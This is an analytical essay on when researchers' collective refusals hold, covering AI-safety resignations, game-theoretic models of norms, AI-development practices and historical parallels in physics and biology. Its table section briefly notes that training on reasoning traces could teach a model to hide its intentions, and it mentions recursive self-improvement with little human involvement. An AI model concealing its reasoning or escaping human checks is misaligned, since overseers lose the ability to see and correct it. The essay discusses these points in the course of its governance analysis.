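A researcher can refuse a particular task without resigning. Her vote and her knowledge then stay inside the company, and her colleagues see her refuse. If she has told them in advance what she would refuse, she is less likely to drift from her own standards. The selection objection has little force against this kind of refusal unless the company fires her for it or moves her away from the decisions that matter.

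### Hinton, Sharma and Coxon

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a business journalist compares the very different responses to three people who left AI companies over safety. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew roughly a million views in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon left the same company in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 100 million views within days.

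Politicians responded to Coxon within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament called for a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg found no comparable response from both parties to the earlier warnings, although people kept referring to Hinton's for years.

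Coxon had unusual support from former colleagues, which may explain the difference. Evan Hubinger publicly backed his warning, and two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, endorsed his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Outsiders no longer had to decide whether to trust one disaffected employee, because several people who still worked there, and had something to lose, were saying much the same. Standing and lost labour can't explain the difference, since Hinton had by far the most standing and Anthropic lost one employee each time.

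The public mood had also changed. When Hinton resigned, ChatGPT was about five months old and data centres weren't yet a political issue. Polls in February and March 2026 were the first to show a majority of Americans opposing data centres. By September, Gallup and the Economist/YouGov had both found at least 71 percent opposed to a local data centre, and governors from both parties had moved to restrict them. Employees across the industry had also signed the July open letter.

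Lichtenberg concludes that the timing was right, but the view counts fit this explanation only loosely. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, though there was hardly any organised opposition to data centres at the time. Sharma's resignation came just as opinion was turning, and drew about a sixth as many views in its first two days. Much of the later hostility was also about electricity bills. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 percent of respondents worried about rising rates. Anger about bills may make people readier to believe the worst of AI companies without necessarily changing their minds about extinction.

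Chance probably also contributed. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it, whether or not it is true. A post that happens to gain attention early can spread much further than an almost identical one. Coxon's hundredfold advantage over Sharma is therefore poor evidence that he had a better argument, or that a hundred times as many people changed their minds.

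The excuse Glover examined also applies in reverse to Coxon. If he had stayed, someone else might have resigned with a similar effect. That seems fairly likely, since so many employees were already worried and the public was already hostile, and to that extent his refusal brought forward a response that was coming anyway. But his colleagues were endorsing what he had said, and it is less clear that they would have spoken so openly without him. The early reaction shows a change in attention and in what politicians and some researchers were willing to say, but not whether anyone on his old team turned down a task.

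## Why the tipping point differs between kinds of research

If only five companies could carry out a dangerous training run, five refusals would prevent it. If 500 groups could build a dangerous model and publish its weights, 499 refusals would not be enough, because the remaining group could put its weights online for anyone to copy. Researchers might be equally worried about both practices, but the norm against publishing has to hold among a hundred times as many groups.

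Six features of a practice account for much of the difference in how many people must agree and how easily their agreement breaks: how many actors can do it, how many it takes to cause the harm, whether others can see a breach, whether a clear line separates what the norm allows from what it forbids, how large the private gain is, and whether a safer substitute exists.

### Establishing a norm and breaking it

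Suppose five companies can carry out a practice, and each will refuse as long as at least three of the others do. If nobody refuses yet, three companies can establish the norm by committing to refuse whatever the others do, because the other two will then follow. Once all five refuse, the norm can survive one breach, since each remaining company still sees three others refusing. After a second breach, each sees only two others refusing, so they all stop refusing.

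When all members of a group have the same threshold, the number needed to establish a norm and the number needed to break it add up to the size of the group, so a norm that takes more members to establish takes fewer to break. For example, if the private gain from a practice rises until each of five companies will refuse it only if the other four do, it takes four companies to establish the norm and one to break it.

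The number of companies it takes to cause the harm can differ from the number it takes to break the norm. If one of five companies publishes the weights of a dangerous model, that is enough to cause the harm, though the other four may keep refusing to publish theirs. Selling face recognition to one more shop does only a little extra harm, but it may start the norm's collapse if rival sellers see the sale and conclude that nobody respects the norm.

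### Total effort, the weakest participant and the strongest effort

Economists define a public good as something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. They had usually assumed that its amount was the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983) analysed two other rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount is the smallest individual contribution, just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest, as when many people look for a cure and only one needs to succeed.

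Scott Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) applies similar categories to goods that countries supply to the whole world. One country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least. Other goods depend on the combined efforts of all countries. A separate chapter covers mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they should not do.

Restraint by AI developers can follow any of the three rules. For example, five companies might each gain 10 units from complete safety and lose 3 units by working towards it.

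If safety depends on total effort, each company that holds back adds 2 units of safety for everyone. The company gains those 2 units too but loses 3 by holding back, so no company holds back, although each would gain a net 7 if they all did.

If safety depends on the weakest participant, nobody is safe unless all five companies hold back. If four hold back, the fifth gains 7 units by joining them and nothing by continuing, so an agreement can hold. But a company that expects even one other to break the agreement does better by continuing.

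If safety depends on the single strongest effort, one company can provide all 10 units, perhaps by inventing a safer method and sharing it. That company ends up with 7 units while the others get 10, so each would rather wait for another company to do it.

Hirshleifer found that the shortage of a public good tends to be much less severe under the weakest-link rule than in the total-effort case, and worse under the best-shot rule. He used this to explain why people are often unusually unselfish in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the predicted pattern in how much people relied on others' contributions. However, players in these experiments chose in sequence, whereas companies often have to decide without knowing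 what their rivals have done.

The weakest-link result is encouraging for a small group of AI developers, but much less so for a large one. With the payoffs above, a company should hold back only if the chance that all the others will do so is above 30 percent. If the others decide independently, each must be about 74 percent likely to hold back when there are four of them, and about 99.8 percent likely when there are 499. The example also leaves out companies that would continue whatever the others did.

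### The unilateralist's curse

When one breach is enough to cause the harm, the chance that a norm fails depends heavily on how many groups are able to break it. If each of N groups independently breaks it with probability p, the chance of at least one breach is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each group has a 1 percent chance of breaking the norm, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent with 5 groups and over 99 percent with 500. To keep it under 5 percent with 500 groups, each group's chance must be about 0.01 percent, a hundred times lower. The risk also grows over time. If each of five groups has a 1 percent chance of breaking the norm every year, the chance of a breach within ten years is about 40 percent.

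Such breaches can happen even if every group cares only about the common good, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each group estimates whether an action would do more good than harm, and some make mistakes. If any group can act alone, the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic group judges it beneficial, even if the average estimate is that it would do more harm than good. Harmful actions therefore go ahead too often, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

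An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), includes a numerical model. Suppose the groups' errors follow a bell curve, and the action's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. Each group then has about a 16 percent chance of mistakenly judging the action beneficial. The chance that at least one group makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four groups, 58 percent with five and 97 percent with twenty. For each group's chance to be as low as 0.01 percent, the harm would have to be about 3.7 standard deviations, so the evidence would have to be overwhelming.

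Better evidence can therefore help a norm even if it doesn't change the average opinion. If the five groups halve the size of their errors by sharing test results, the chance that any of them goes ahead falls from 58 to 11 percent. However, Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing information may itself be the action in dispute.

One of their historical examples shows how easy it is to miscount the groups, in this case by counting only governments. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

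The paper also proposes ways to lift the curse. A group can ask what it should conclude if everyone else judged the action harmful, since its own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, two groups should each act only if the benefit appears to be at least 0.54 standard deviations, and four groups should each require 1. A simpler solution is to let one member decide for everybody. Even an arbitrary choice, such as the tallest member, would remove the bias towards action, though hardly anyone would accept it. Bostrom and colleagues prefer relying on existing laws and customs, such as an agreement among scientific journals to screen papers for information that people could easily misuse. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". A company follows this advice if it thinks its model is safe to release but holds it back because others object.

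The unilateralist's curse can also apply to vetoes. If any one of five people can block a useful experiment, the most pessimistic of them decides, and too few useful experiments go ahead. Most refusals by AI researchers don't block the work, because a manager can give it to somebody else.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, as Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit, the historical record doesn't support their principle. The arithmetic can't settle that dispute because it assumes the action is harmful. If the action is beneficial, it helps to have many groups that can take it, since one of them probably will. The case for a norm against a practice still requires evidence that the practice is dangerous.

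### Visibility, clear lines and substitutes

Other actors can punish only the breaches they discover. Suppose a company gains 3 units by breaking a norm and loses 10 units in reputation and staff if anyone finds out. On average, the company benefits from breaking the norm if the chance of discovery is below 30 percent. When research is visible, companies can also check that their rivals are following the norm, but a breach can immediately lead others to start abandoning it.

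A norm with an unclear boundary causes trouble even among companies that want to comply. Rivals can easily tell whether a company has published a model's weights, but if the norm covers only "dangerous" models, they can't easily tell a breach from an honest disagreement about which models are dangerous.

A numerical threshold can make the line clear, but it goes out of date. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would reach about 10 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A rule that concerned a handful of companies when they agreed to it could apply to far more within a few years, and changing the threshold would mean reopening the argument.

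A safer substitute reduces the private gain from the dangerous practice, because that gain is measured against the best permitted alternative. In the earlier payoff example, a substitute that provided two thirds of the practice's benefit would reduce the private gain from 3 to 1 and the threshold from 100 percent to 50 percent. But inventing the substitute is a best-shot problem, in which one success is enough for everyone, so each company may wait for another to do it. Universities or governments could pay for that work without persuading any company to go first.

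### Who can train at the frontier

About five companies were at the frontier at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives their capacity as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The central estimates were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The uncertainty is large, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind may not be real.

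Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that the companies with the most chips don't necessarily have the best models. It notes that Amazon and Microsoft may also have a great deal of computing power for their own models, and estimates that the leading five labs together probably used less than half of the world's supply. Additional competitors would therefore not have to wait for more chips to be made, though they would have to outbid the current users.

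OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on computing in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

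A single training run is much cheaper. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the remaining development spending goes on finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs for models it released. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively over comparable twelve-month periods.

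Companies with far smaller budgets can thus build capable models and aren't far behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

### Six practices compared

The table applies the six features to six practices. It is this reference's own analysis. The figure of five actors comes from Epoch AI's estimates, and the other counts are rough guesses.

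A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working toward an answer. Training on it means rewarding or penalising what the model writes there, which could teach the model to hide its intentions. Automating AI research can lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement.

| Practice | Actors able to do it | Enough to cause harm | Can others see a breach? | Is the line clear? | Private gain | Safer substitute |
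|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training at the frontier | About 5 | One | Partly: data centres are visible, training runs are not | No: the frontier moves | Very large | Partial: smaller or slower runs |
| Releasing model weights | Dozens | One | Yes, at once | Yes | Large for followers, small for leaders | Yes: access through the developer's servers |
| Publishing a training method | Thousands | One | Yes, at once | No: most methods have harmless uses | Prestige for academics, little for companies | Partial: results without the details |
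| Training on reasoning traces | About 5 at the frontier, dozens in all | One, through its own models | Hardly | Mostly | Small to moderate | Yes: reward only the final answers |
| Automating AI research | About 5 at the frontier | One | Hardly | No: it is a matter of degree | Very large | Partial: people check each step |
| Building a weapon or surveillance application | Hundreds | One for some harm, which grows with use | Sometimes: contracts may be secret | Depends on the application | Large for specialists, small for others | Seldom |

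Each row leads to a prediction that events could contradict.

**Training at the frontier.** Few companies would have to agree to halt larger training runs, but each would lose heavily by stopping alone. The prediction is therefore that no developer will hold back from larger runs for a whole year while its main rivals continue. If a long halt does come, nearly all of the companies are expected to begin it within weeks of one another.

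**Releasing model weights.** Leading companies can easily agree not to release weights because they make money by selling access, but the companies behind them gain customers by releasing theirs. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* cites a survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23 percent a year earlier. The best open-weight models should therefore stay within a year of the best closed ones, even if most of the leaders refuse to release theirs. This prediction would be wrong if the gap grew beyond a year while several developers could still close it.

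Once several independent groups can discover a dangerous training method, voluntary silence will probably not keep it unpublished for more than two or three years. A counterexample would be competing groups at different institutions that all stayed silent for longer because of the danger, without an order from a government or an employer. Trade secrets don't count, because a company will keep a profitable method secret even if it is harmless.

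A company gives up fairly little by refusing to train on reasoning traces, so frontier developers can probably adopt a norm against it without a law. Outsiders can hardly see a breach, so most breaches will probably come to light months later, through the developers' own disclosures. These predictions would be wrong if outsiders regularly caught breaches within days, or if developers openly dropped the norm while the practice still gained them little.

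**Automating AI research** may bring the largest private gain. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals without this. The prediction is therefore that AI will do a growing share of the research at every frontier developer, including those whose leaders call this dangerous. The prediction would be wrong if one developer kept AI's share of its research level for a year while that share rose at its rivals.

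Companies that earn little from building weapon or surveillance applications will probably be the first to refuse such work, and the customers they turn away will probably find another supplier within a year. It would be evidence against this if specialist suppliers led a refusal, or if a refusal left a major customer without a supplier for more than a year. A refusal that only delays a customer can still do some good, because the harm grows as the application is used.

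### What happens when costs fall

A norm among five companies may only delay a dangerous practice, because an ability that only frontier developers have today spreads to dozens of others as chips and methods improve. One breach may be enough to defeat the norm's purpose. If the models in Epoch AI's projection each came from a different group with a 1 percent chance of breaking a norm, the chance of at least one breach would be 26 percent with 30 groups and 87 percent with 200. Some developers build several models, so these figures overstate the increase, but the risk still rises as more groups gain the ability.

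Epoch AI's projection also suggests that the frontier itself will stay less crowded. In its central scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth as much computing power as the largest training run, though the more extreme scenarios give 3 and 56. A norm about being far ahead of everyone else could therefore apply to few actors for years, while a norm about any fixed level of ability soon applies to many.

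If the five leading companies stopped training larger models, their followers would keep advancing until they could train models larger than the leaders' largest. The halt would then depend on companies that had never agreed to it.

How long this takes depends partly on how much followers learn from leaders. Denain and Wu explain that followers can read publications, hear rumours, train on the output of leading models or learn that something is possible. If nobody at the frontier has tried a practice, followers must do the expensive experiments themselves. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, exploring and then building costs ten times as much as the final runs alone. If costs fell threefold a year, a follower that would otherwise have copied everything would need about two more years to afford both.

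This estimate of the delay is on the high side, because no follower copies everything and the leaders may already have published much of what is needed. There is also little evidence that followers save much by copying. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research computing on final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that copies, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

Costs may not fall quickly for everyone either. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20 percent of the world's supply and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, which gives them about 80 percent within five years. Potential rivals would then struggle to get chips. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) regards the market's structure as unsettled and describes some possible futures in which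 entering it takes little capital and others in which it takes a great deal.

New developers are also more likely to break some norms than others. A new developer that needs customers has a strong reason to release its weights, but it may lose little by not training on reasoning traces. When a practice greatly benefits the developer that adopts it, the five companies would have to use the time to change the conditions that later developers face, for example by sharing a safer substitute or supporting a law that applies to everyone.

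## Four tests from physics and biology

Few norms in AI development are old enough to show how long such agreements last or what ends them. Physics and biology have a longer record. At least four times, some physicists or biologists have tried to keep their own field from doing something they feared could cause great harm, although a single laboratory that disagreed could have done it anyway.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

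In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction that might power an enormously destructive bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to stop physicists from publishing what they found.

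Szilard had no job or home at the time. When he suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that nobody publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. In the letter as Weart summarises it, he was more tentative. He mentioned that physicists in New York were discussing secrecy and that he might send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, describing his own work on fission, but he did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that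 the Americans had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

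When the French paper reached New York, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which decides whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He and his friends quickly recruited others. A group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers, and two leading British physicists pledged support. Niels Bohr agreed to go along, although he doubted that either a bomb or secrecy would work. The editor of the *Physical Review* joined too, so the organisers could reach almost any other American who tried to publish on the subject. On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to ask the French to delay publication as well.

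The French refused. They believed in open science and expected nuclear power to come long before any bomb. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written. If they held back and others didn't, they would lose credit for their discoveries and perhaps funding for their nuclear energy work. If they had thought each of six other laboratories was 90 percent likely to keep its word, independently of the rest, they would have put the chance that all six did so at only 53 percent.

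The French also favored publishing because they wrongly believed the secret was already out. An American news service had confused their discovery with a harmless kind of neutron emission that the Washington group had reported in February. Szilard cabled a correction, but Joliot-Curie still answered that they should publish.

George Pegram, the senior physicist whom Fermi and Szilard had asked to decide for Columbia, then concluded that secrecy was hopeless. He didn't know how many others had already agreed to it. Columbia published its papers, and the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The French estimate persuaded many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Joliot-Curie's refusal was probably pivotal, because most of the other groups had agreed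 to secrecy and Pegram gave up soon after hearing that Joliot-Curie had refused.

War broke out in September, and scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Those in the United States mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee to organise secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra, because they had not yet made their names and would lose a lot by not publishing. The committee left the matter to the physicists.

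Szilard therefore started with his own work, and in February 1940 he withheld a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. He later persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side. Keeping the measurement secret may have affected the war, because German scientists later got the carbon measurement wrong and abandoned carbon as a reactor material. They relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

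The secrecy still depended on Szilard hearing about each paper in time. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't realized their work was related to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, was already writing to journal editors to ask them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee would release the harmless papers and circulate the others privately, and he expected to publish those later with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks the arrangement covered all American research on fission.

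Under Breit's plan, an author no longer had to guess whether his rivals would publish, because the journals would hold back their papers too. He also lost less by waiting to publish, since the original date protected his claim to have been first. Fear also made people more willing to withhold their work. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. France was collapsing while the editors were deciding, so it is impossible to say how well the plan would have worked in peacetime.

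The physicists ran this system without the government, starting about 18 months before the United States entered the war. However, their norm was only against publishing. They continued the research, and Szilard had helped set up the government committee to support it.

### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg combined the DNA of a virus that can cause cancer with bacterial genes and planned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, colleagues who feared the altered bacteria might escape persuaded him to halt the experiment.

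Other researchers soon found ways to copy DNA from almost any organism, so refusals by one laboratory could no longer contain the danger. In April 1974 Berg met James Watson, David Baltimore and several other prominent biologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they asked everyone to suspend some experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes the suspended work as experiments that used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

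Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg 2004). Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this isn't certain. But an academic biologist had little to gain from a forbidden experiment without publishing it, which would have revealed the violation.

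The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists as well as lawyers and journalists. It replaced the moratorium with graded rules. Most experiments could resume under strict precautions, while those with highly pathogenic organisms or toxic genes remained forbidden. In 1976, after the field had relied on voluntary restraint for less than two years, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, issued its own guidelines and made them a condition of funding. A laboratory that broke them risked its funding as well as its reputation.

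At Asilomar, Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and participants began to draw up guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability, according to the historian Luis Campos in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). His account is less flattering than the common view of the meeting as a model of scientists governing themselves. The scientists also wanted to keep control of their field. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* quotes Berg telling the meeting, "We must start high and work down," and warning that others might impose standards if its recommendations looked self-serving.

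Berg later gave two accounts of how dangerous the organisers had thought the experiments were. In 2007 he said that they had overestimated the risks, but that they had no data and were sensible to be prudent. In 2015 he recalled that members of his committee believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", though none of them could say the risk was zero. Both accounts can be true if the precautions were stricter than the committee's private opinions would have justified. His memory may also have changed. By the time he spoke, biologists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and people who know how something turned out often misremember what they expected.

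If the 2015 recollection is accurate, the biologists stopped because they couldn't rule out disaster, not because they thought it was likely. They were also willing to stop because a seven-month pause was a small sacrifice and might keep stricter laws away. AI researchers may therefore agree to pause without being convinced that catastrophe is probable, provided the pause is short and they trust that it will end.

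Berg thought the scientists had won the public's trust because those who raised the alarm were the ones who most wanted to do the experiments. In 2004 he doubted that the same approach would work for newer disputes, including the one over changing human genes, because financial interests and religious or ethical conflicts had become so strong. Commercial interest had already begun during the moratorium, when Stanford University sought a patent on the technique. Genentech opened in 1976 to sell products made with it, so scientists asking for a halt a few years later would have had to persuade companies with investors.

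### Heritable genome editing, 2015 to 2026

Doctors can edit a sick patient's genes without affecting the patient's children, but a child born from an edited embryo may pass the changes on to later generations. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made editing embryos seem feasible. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. No single person led this refusal, and most scientists gave up nothing by joining it, since few had planned to make such a baby.

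At the second summit, in 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, partly because CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes, perhaps even the loss of a whole chromosome (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). He received a three-year prison sentence in 2019.

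His breach doesn't seem to have encouraged others to follow. The biologist Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who had worked in the field for six years, told reporters for Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* that he had seen no sign of anyone pushing embryo editing towards the clinic until 2025. The prison sentence must have deterred some people, so other scientists' disapproval can't be the only reason. But those who hoped to use the technique one day had good reason to disapprove loudly, because they stood to lose if a reckless experiment discredited it and they didn't yet want to do the same thing themselves.

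But in 2025 three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering editing embryos for use in pregnancies. That May, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) and two other bodies called for a ten-year global moratorium. They repeated the call in November, after news reports about the companies, in *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (ISCT, 2025).

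Researchers had also improved the tools. Base editing, a newer form of CRISPR, changes one letter of DNA at a time, and Hunt describes two studies from 2026 that used it in human embryos with unprecedented precision. The biologist Amander Clark, who took no part in the studies, said that six years earlier she had considered using gene editing in embryos a "non-starter" but now thought it might be possible. But the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, called for a temporary moratorium because the science was moving so fast.

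The potential market is large. Before he co-founded Preventive, Lucas Harrington estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while gene therapies for people already ill often cost millions per patient. For NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), reporters visited Origin Genomics, which Cathy Tie founded after Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. One couple, who feared passing on a gene that causes cancer, had donated three embryos and invested in the company.

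Origin was still testing its tools on cells in September 2026, so it had not broken the norm against making edited babies. Tie hopes to produce enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift the ban that stops the American drug regulator from considering such experiments. The law professor Alta Charo told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules, a danger that an American ban would not prevent. According to Hunt, 70 countries have laws against heritable editing.

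He Jiankui's breach therefore appears to have strengthened the norm for several years, and the later weakening has more to do with better tools and new money. The norm's wording also contributed, because a rule against proceeding until a technique is safe loses force as the technique improves, even if everybody obeys it. That is reasonable if safety is the only concern. But people who fear designer babies had relied on the same rule, and they now have to defend their objection separately. A norm against training an AI model "until we can control it" would have the same weakness for anyone who thinks nobody should ever build such a model.

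### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Ornes recounts that in February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass, who was there. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the foundation later awarded a $3 million grant for work towards mirror cells, and the biologist Kate Adamala was one of the recipients.

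Around the same time, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological dangers, including mirror bacteria. Esvelt came to fear that immune systems would fail to recognise the bacteria and that few natural predators could eat them. In February 2022 he explained this over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman couldn't find a mistake, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. From late 2023, a growing group that included Adamala tried and failed to refute the idea. Glass became worried in early 2024. He said of the conversation that persuaded him, "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill."

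In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), and a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Adamala and a co-author, the biochemist Michael Kay, had once hoped to help build such organisms. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that the technology was 10 to 30 years away.

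Ornes describes these scientists as changing their minds after examining the evidence. Nothing suggests that Relman or Adamala was waiting for a certain number of colleagues to go first, as people in Granovetter's crowd do. Social influence mattered more after publication. The group had talked privately for almost three years, so the rest of the field learned of 38 refusals at once, two of them from Nobel laureates. A biologist who would have hesitated to follow one critic could now follow several of the people who knew most about the subject. The French physicists in 1939 had only Szilard and Weisskopf to follow.

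Institutions then acted unusually early. By the spring of 2026, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charitable funders had announced that they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating one, and in March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General described the risks as "extraordinarily high". NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a policy, released on 28 July, that forbids federal funding for what the American government calls dangerous gain-of-function research, including the creation of mirror organisms.

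CITI Program, which trains researchers to follow such rules, notes that the policy doesn't ban privately funded work. There is also no binding global prohibition, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by hosts of a September 2026 conference on the subject in Singapore. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass described the kind of breach he expects, in which a future drug company promises to keep its mirror life safely contained. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium today, so the norm has not yet been tested by anyone able to break it.

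Some scientists reject these warnings. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete and survive poorly. He told Ornes that he would rank them about 382nd among threats to humanity. Other critics point out that the immune system already recognises both the left-handed and right-handed forms of certain sugars. Experiments on mirror molecules could help settle part of this dispute, but nobody could directly test how mirror bacteria would spread without making them.

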